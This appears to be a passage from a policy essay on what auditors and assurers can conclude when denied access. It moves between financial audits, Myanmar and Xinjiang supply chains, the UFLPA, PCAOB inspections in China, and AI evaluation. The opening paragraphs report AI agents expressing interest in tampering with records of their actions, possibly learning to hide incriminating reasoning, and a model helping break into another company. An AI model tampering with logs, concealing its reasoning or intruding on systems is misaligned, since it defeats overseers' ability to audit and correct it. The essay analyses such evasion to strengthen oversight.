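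Reasoning that a model writes while working on a task can be much better evidence than its answers to an interviewer. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. They often explained why in their reasoning, which they didn't seem interested in disguising. That may change if developers penalize incriminating thoughts during training, since a model could learn to leave them out without giving up the behavior.

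An auditor can't repeat a past shift at a factory, but an AI evaluator can rerun a past situation hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, if the company has saved the model's weights, instructions and inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm's AI assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs and the documents the assistant used, and rerun the parts it controls. Only the model's developer can check whether corrupted training data caused the behavior. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers has to infer the cause, with much less confidence.

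Some evidence disappears quickly. A running model's internal calculations and the exact text it is processing may be gone within seconds unless someone saves them, and companies routinely delete or overwrite logs. Weights last longer, but rerunning the model may still give different results because its output is partly random and the documents or websites it used may have changed. Investigators therefore need to collect the records that will disappear soonest first, and companies need to save those records before anyone knows there will be an investigation.

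Saved evidence also helps only if investigators can access it. OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face attack it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model most involved, so METR couldn't query it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped break into another company, but it kept METR from putting the model back in the same situation to see what would have stopped it. If OpenAI keeps the weights and the records, someone could still run that experiment years from now.

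## What an assurer may conclude without access

An assurer without access can decline to give any conclusion, rely on substitute evidence and report as usual, or report only what the evidence supports and list what it failed to establish. METR did the last of these when it couldn't question a model that OpenAI had made inaccessible and had to rely on transcripts. Lawmakers have added a fourth option, which is to presume a violation until someone proves otherwise. Companies and governments also learn from each rule whether they will face consequences for keeping inspectors out.

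### No conclusion

Financial auditors have a scope limitation when they can't obtain the evidence they need for a conclusion. If no alternative procedure supplies that evidence, the result under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect.

| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
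|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets, including $8 million of stock in a warehouse that fighting has cut off. The auditor can give a qualified opinion, approving the accounts except for the possible effects of the stock. If the warehouse holds $70 million of stock, she will probably have to disclaim, or state that she gives no opinion.

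An auditor who issues a disclaimer must still describe any misstatements she found, so a company can't use the disclaimer to hide them. If managers are blocking her access, she asks them to lift the restriction, tells the board and tries other procedures. If the gap in evidence is still pervasive, she resigns where that is practicable and lawful. An auditor who expects such a restriction to lead to a disclaimer should normally refuse the job. The five firms that stopped auditing in Xinjiang made much the same choice.

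An assurer has the simplest case for giving no conclusion when the evidence would look the same whatever the truth was, because it then has nothing to report. Another reason to give none is that readers take comfort from any clean result, as MSCI did when it removed Volkswagen's red flag. Withholding a conclusion also gives a company that needs an opinion a reason to restore access.

But some of the evidence is usually still useful. The UN human rights office reached findings about detention in Xinjiang without a free inspection, and readers would have lost those findings if it had stayed silent. Readers can also take "no opinion" to mean "no problem found". Withholding an opinion creates pressure to restore access only where somebody insists on having one. US securities regulators generally reject accounts that carry a disclaimer, so a listed company has to solve the problem. By contrast,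 a factory that a careful auditor turns down can look for a careless one. In Xinjiang, the authorities had harassed auditors, so the auditors' departure put little pressure on them.

### A limited conclusion

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI companies in January 2026. Each level pairs a kind of access with the claims that access can support. They also give loose estimates of the costs.

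| Level | Access | Example of a claim it supports | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents; usually weeks | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, staff interviews; months | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
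| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything; years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

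At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they check that the model they tested is the one customers get, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

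They would also make each conclusion expire when its conditions no longer hold, for example after the company changes the model. The Responsible Minerals Initiative did the opposite when it extended old assessments of Chinese smelters "until further notice".

The argument for limited conclusions rests on three premises, all open to challenge:

- **An assurer can support a narrow claim when a broad one is out of reach.** "We found no dangerous ability in three weeks of testing" can be true whatever the company is hiding. But customers want to know whether the system is safe, which is a different claim.
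- **Readers will notice the level.** Some will, but a company can advertise that it passed an independent audit and leave out which kind.
- **Deeper access makes the conclusion more reliable.** This is plausible, but the levels describe what auditors see and do, and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level are wrong. Suppose 20 percent of systems have a serious flaw, and an audit catches 30 percent of those flaws with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 15 percent. If the audit catches 70 percent, the probability falls to 7 percent.

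An assurer's actual access also sometimes doesn't match any one level. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood read more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which goes well beyond AAL-1, but they couldn't send the model any questions, even though that ability is assumed at AAL-1. In such a case, a list of what the assurer saw and couldn't see is more useful than a level.

A company at AAL-1 has little reason to be more open unless customers, insurers or regulators would treat it better at AAL-2.

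### Substitutes as usual: the dispute over Myanmar

After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, clothing brands had to decide whether substitute evidence was good enough to keep buying from the country. The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), a British alliance of companies, unions and charities, commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Due Diligence Design and published it on September 12, 2022. ETI concluded that the clothing industry there faced serious obstacles to responsible business, but left each member to decide whether to stay.

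Members made different decisions. Primark announced that month that it would work toward leaving, and Marks & Spencer followed in October. H&M decided in August 2023 to phase out its orders because it was finding its own standards harder to meet. The Danish company Bestseller kept buying. Brands that stayed promised "heightened" due diligence, which UN guidance recommends in conflict areas. It combines closer checks on suppliers with an assessment of whether the company's business makes the conflict worse.

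Their main argument was that leaving would hurt the workers. The legal minimum wage was 4,800 kyat a day, about $2, and the International Labour Organization estimated that garment employment had already fallen by 27 percent in 2021. A worker whose factory closed might get no severance pay and find no other job, or end up sewing for a buyer that didn't ask about working conditions. But IndustriALL, a global union federation, and its allies in Myanmar wanted brands to leave, and thought that depriving the military of money and legitimacy justified the lost jobs. Neither side could show what most workers wanted, because union leaders in hiding can't easily poll their members and workers can't speak freely to brands.

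Brands also had to assume that closer checks would find abuse, although the outside audits they commissioned after allegations had mostly found none. A brand that finds abuse must also be able to stop it. A large buyer can demand back pay or the reinstatement of a dismissed worker, but it loses that influence when it leaves. An employer who can call in soldiers has less need to bargain, and each departure leaves the remaining brands together with a smaller share of the factory's orders.

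Staying is also easier to defend if the industry does little to support the military. Gas exports earned the regime far more than clothing did. Still, factories pay taxes, and from 2022 the central bank made exporters convert much of their foreign income into kyat at an official rate.

The brands' dispute combined the decision to stay in Myanmar with the decision to vouch for factories there, and an assurer should separate the two. A brand can reasonably stay to protect jobs while admitting that it can't vouch for conditions in its suppliers' factories, but it can't reasonably give those factories a normal clean report. Substitute evidence can support a normal conclusion when it bears on the right fact and the inspected party doesn't control it, as later sales can when an auditor has missed a stock count. Such evidence was hard to get in Myanmar because the people who knew most about working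 conditions risked arrest if they talked.

If buyers accept weak substitutes as equal to an inspection, the military loses nothing by suppressing unions. If every buyer leaves, none remains to reward a factory owner who lets workers speak to outsiders. A brand could offer some reward for openness by giving its remaining orders to factories where workers can safely meet independent organizations.

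### A presumption of forced labor

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-78*, 2021) shifts the burden of proof to the importer. Since June 2022, customs must presume that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on the act's list, are products of forced labor. Customs can make an exception only if the importer has followed official guidance, answered every inquiry and shown by "clear and convincing evidence" that forced labor played no part. In a ruling under a similar law on North Korean workers, U.S. Customs and Border Protection explained that this standard generally requires a claim to be highly probable, not just more likely than not.

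Importers whose goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company have an easier route than rebutting the presumption. Mondaq's *New Compliance Tools* (2026) explains that they can ask customs to find that the act doesn't apply. They typically submit purchase orders, invoices, payment and production records, and transport documents that trace each material to its source. If customs only suspects a connection, the importer has 30 days to respond to a detention notice. If customs has determined that the goods themselves came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it excludes them, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

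According to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook* (2026), guidance from June 2026 treats a submission as insufficient if information is missing for even one supplier in the chain. Sworn statements alone are not enough. If a product has 12 suppliers and each has a 95 percent chance of answering in full, the importer has only a 54 percent chance of a complete file, even if the goods were made without forced labor. Meanwhile, the importer usually pays for storage and may have to post a bond worth three times the value of the goods.

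Customs detained goods worth $3.94 billion between June 2022 and early 2026, and 83 percent of that value was in a category made up mostly of solar products, according to PV Tech's *VSUN solar modules detained under UFLPA* (2026).

Counts of shipments are less reliable. Kelley Drye's *U.S. Government Announces Largest Expansion Of The UFLPA Entity List In History* (2026) puts detentions at about 900 a month, while Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) counts roughly 7,325 in the peak fiscal year, 2025, or about 610 a month. Troutman also reports just over 18,000 shipments reviewed by early 2026, yet by July the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Announces the Addition of 43 Companies to the UFLPA Entity List* (2026) claimed customs had denied entry to more than 24,300. The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved The Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* (2026) mentions a change in how customs counts,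 which may explain part of the difference.

Customs released about half of detained shipments before 2025, and about 35 percent if 2025 is included, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy*. A high release rate doesn't show that officials are lenient, because an importer who shows that the act doesn't apply never has to meet the clear-and-convincing standard. Mondaq, however, takes the rate as a hint that officials don't consistently apply that standard.

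The case for the presumption depends on four claims:

1. Forced labor is common enough in Xinjiang to make goods from there suspect from the start.
2. Importers and suppliers can get evidence that customs officers can't.
3. Admitting tainted goods is worse than turning away clean ones.
4. Companies and the Chinese government will respond by opening up.

China disputes the claim about how common forced labor is but has prevented the independent checks that could settle the matter. A more specific objection concerns listed companies, some of which operate far from Xinjiang. The US government needs only "reasonable cause" to list a company. In *Ninestar Corp. v. United States*, the Chinese printer maker Ninestar argued that the government should have to show its allegation was more likely true than not. In February 2024, the US trade court refused to suspend Ninestar's listing while the case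 continued.

Suppliers can get records that customs can't, but only for some questions. A spinner in Vietnam can show where it bought its cotton, but a factory in Xinjiang has no comparable way to show that its workers are free to leave. Suppose a customs officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a shipment was made without forced labor, and requires 80 percent to release it. The importer then needs evidence that is at least four times as likely to come from a factory without forced labor as from one with it. If frightened workers would give the same answers at either factory, even a thousand interviews would leave the officer's estimate at 50 percent.

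For this reason, Allen & Overy's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Increases Pressure on U.S. Businesses* (2022) warned that the presumption might amount to a complete ban. That is nearly true for goods from Xinjiang, where an honest factory has no practical way to clear itself. The act's defenders have to argue that the ban is justified even though it shuts out honest factories. Outside the region, companies mainly have to show where their materials came from, which honest ones can do, though not always in 30 days.

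Turning away clean goods can be costly. Customs detained modules from VSUN, a solar manufacturer in Vietnam, and its parent company expected to lose between $18 million and $31 million. The parent insisted that it used no raw materials from the Uyghur region but acknowledged that customs had not found enough evidence for an exception. Outsiders can't tell whether VSUN was guilty or was innocent but kept poor records. Whether such losses are acceptable is a question of values, and the people harmed include workers at clean factories.

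The claim about opening up has fared worst. At a hearing recorded in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Factories and Fraud in the PRC* (2024), Representative James McGovern, who led the legislation, said it was meant to give companies and China an incentive to change. He said companies responded by ordering more audits, while China retaliated against auditors and those who cooperated with them. His best-known example, the closure of Shenzhen Verité, came several months before the act became law, so the act can't have caused it. But China's countermeasures of August 2026 were an explicit response to US sanctions over Xinjiang, and they made it harder for importers to get the evidence they need.

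Importers can also face pressure from both governments. Steptoe warns that companies could be sued in China for dropping a Chinese supplier over foreign sanctions or human rights rules. It advises companies to base such decisions on neutral commercial criteria, which would make the real reasons harder for outsiders to see.

### The audit files that China opened

A similar dispute between American inspectors and China over financial audits ended differently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. For more than a decade, China refused it unrestricted access to audit files, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Investors could read an auditor's opinion on a Chinese company, but American inspectors could not check the work behind it.

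Pressure for a law grew in 2020, when the coffee chain Luckin admitted that employees had fabricated sales. An anonymous report had already accused the company, citing 11,260 hours of video from its shops and more than 25,000 customer receipts. This was a rare case of substitute evidence exposing a fraud. That December, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act required US exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if a foreign government kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

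In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that it couldn't carry out complete inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. The following August, it signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see the complete files and question the auditors. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its determination, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

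The PCAOB published its first findings in May 2023:

| Audit firm | Audits inspected | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen, mainland China | 4 | 4 |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 |

A deficiency here means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022, the deficiency rate was about 40 percent. If the eight audits had been drawn at random from a population with that rate, the chance of seven or more being deficient would have been less than 1 percent.

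However, the inspectors concentrated on large or risky audits rather than choosing at random, and the PCAOB's chair said high rates were to be expected in places it was inspecting for the first time. Eight audits are also too few to give a precise rate for China, but they do show that serious weaknesses at two of the world's best-known audit firms went undetected during years without inspection. The 40 percent figure is also sobering, because most of those auditors had the access they needed and were regularly inspected.

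On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the inspection agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, since it put some of the most sensitive files out of inspectors' reach. When a rule forces companies to either allow inspection or leave, an assurer will lose access to some of the cases it most wants to see.

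### What each rule rewards

Both US laws penalized companies for a lack of access that the Chinese government controlled, but only the delisting law restored any access. It offered Beijing a clear deal. If Beijing let inspectors see the files, Chinese companies worth roughly $1 trillion could stay on American exchanges. Bad audits would embarrass the audit firms but wouldn't undo the deal, and Beijing didn't have to admit wrongdoing.

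The forced labor law doesn't reward access. If China let auditors interview workers freely in Xinjiang, the presumption would still apply until importers proved that particular goods were made without forced labor. Access would help China only if the auditors found little forced labor, and could make its position much worse if they found a lot. A government that expects a bad result therefore has good reason to keep auditors out. Congress could reward access, for example by giving importers more time to respond when goods come from places that allow independent interviews, but it would have to make sure that staged interviews didn't qualify.

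An AI company usually controls access to its own systems, so its refusal to grant access can be evidence of a hidden problem, unlike a factory's obedience to a national ban. Suppose 60 percent of companies with a serious hidden problem refuse an evaluator's request, and 20 percent of other companies do. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of a problem from 10 percent to 25 percent. If a law forbids every company to cooperate, all of them refuse, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent.

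Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but under that standard the auditor qualifies the opinion, disclaims one or resigns, and none of these means the accounts are false. An adverse inference is stronger, and in the example above an auditor who treated a refusal as proof would be wrong three times out of four. It would be safer to withhold a clean conclusion and publish the refusal and the company's reason for it.

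The reason for refusing access matters because some refusals are justified, as OpenAI's was when it locked away the model from the Hugging Face attack. But security would be a much less convincing explanation if a company also refused a later supervised test in an isolated environment.
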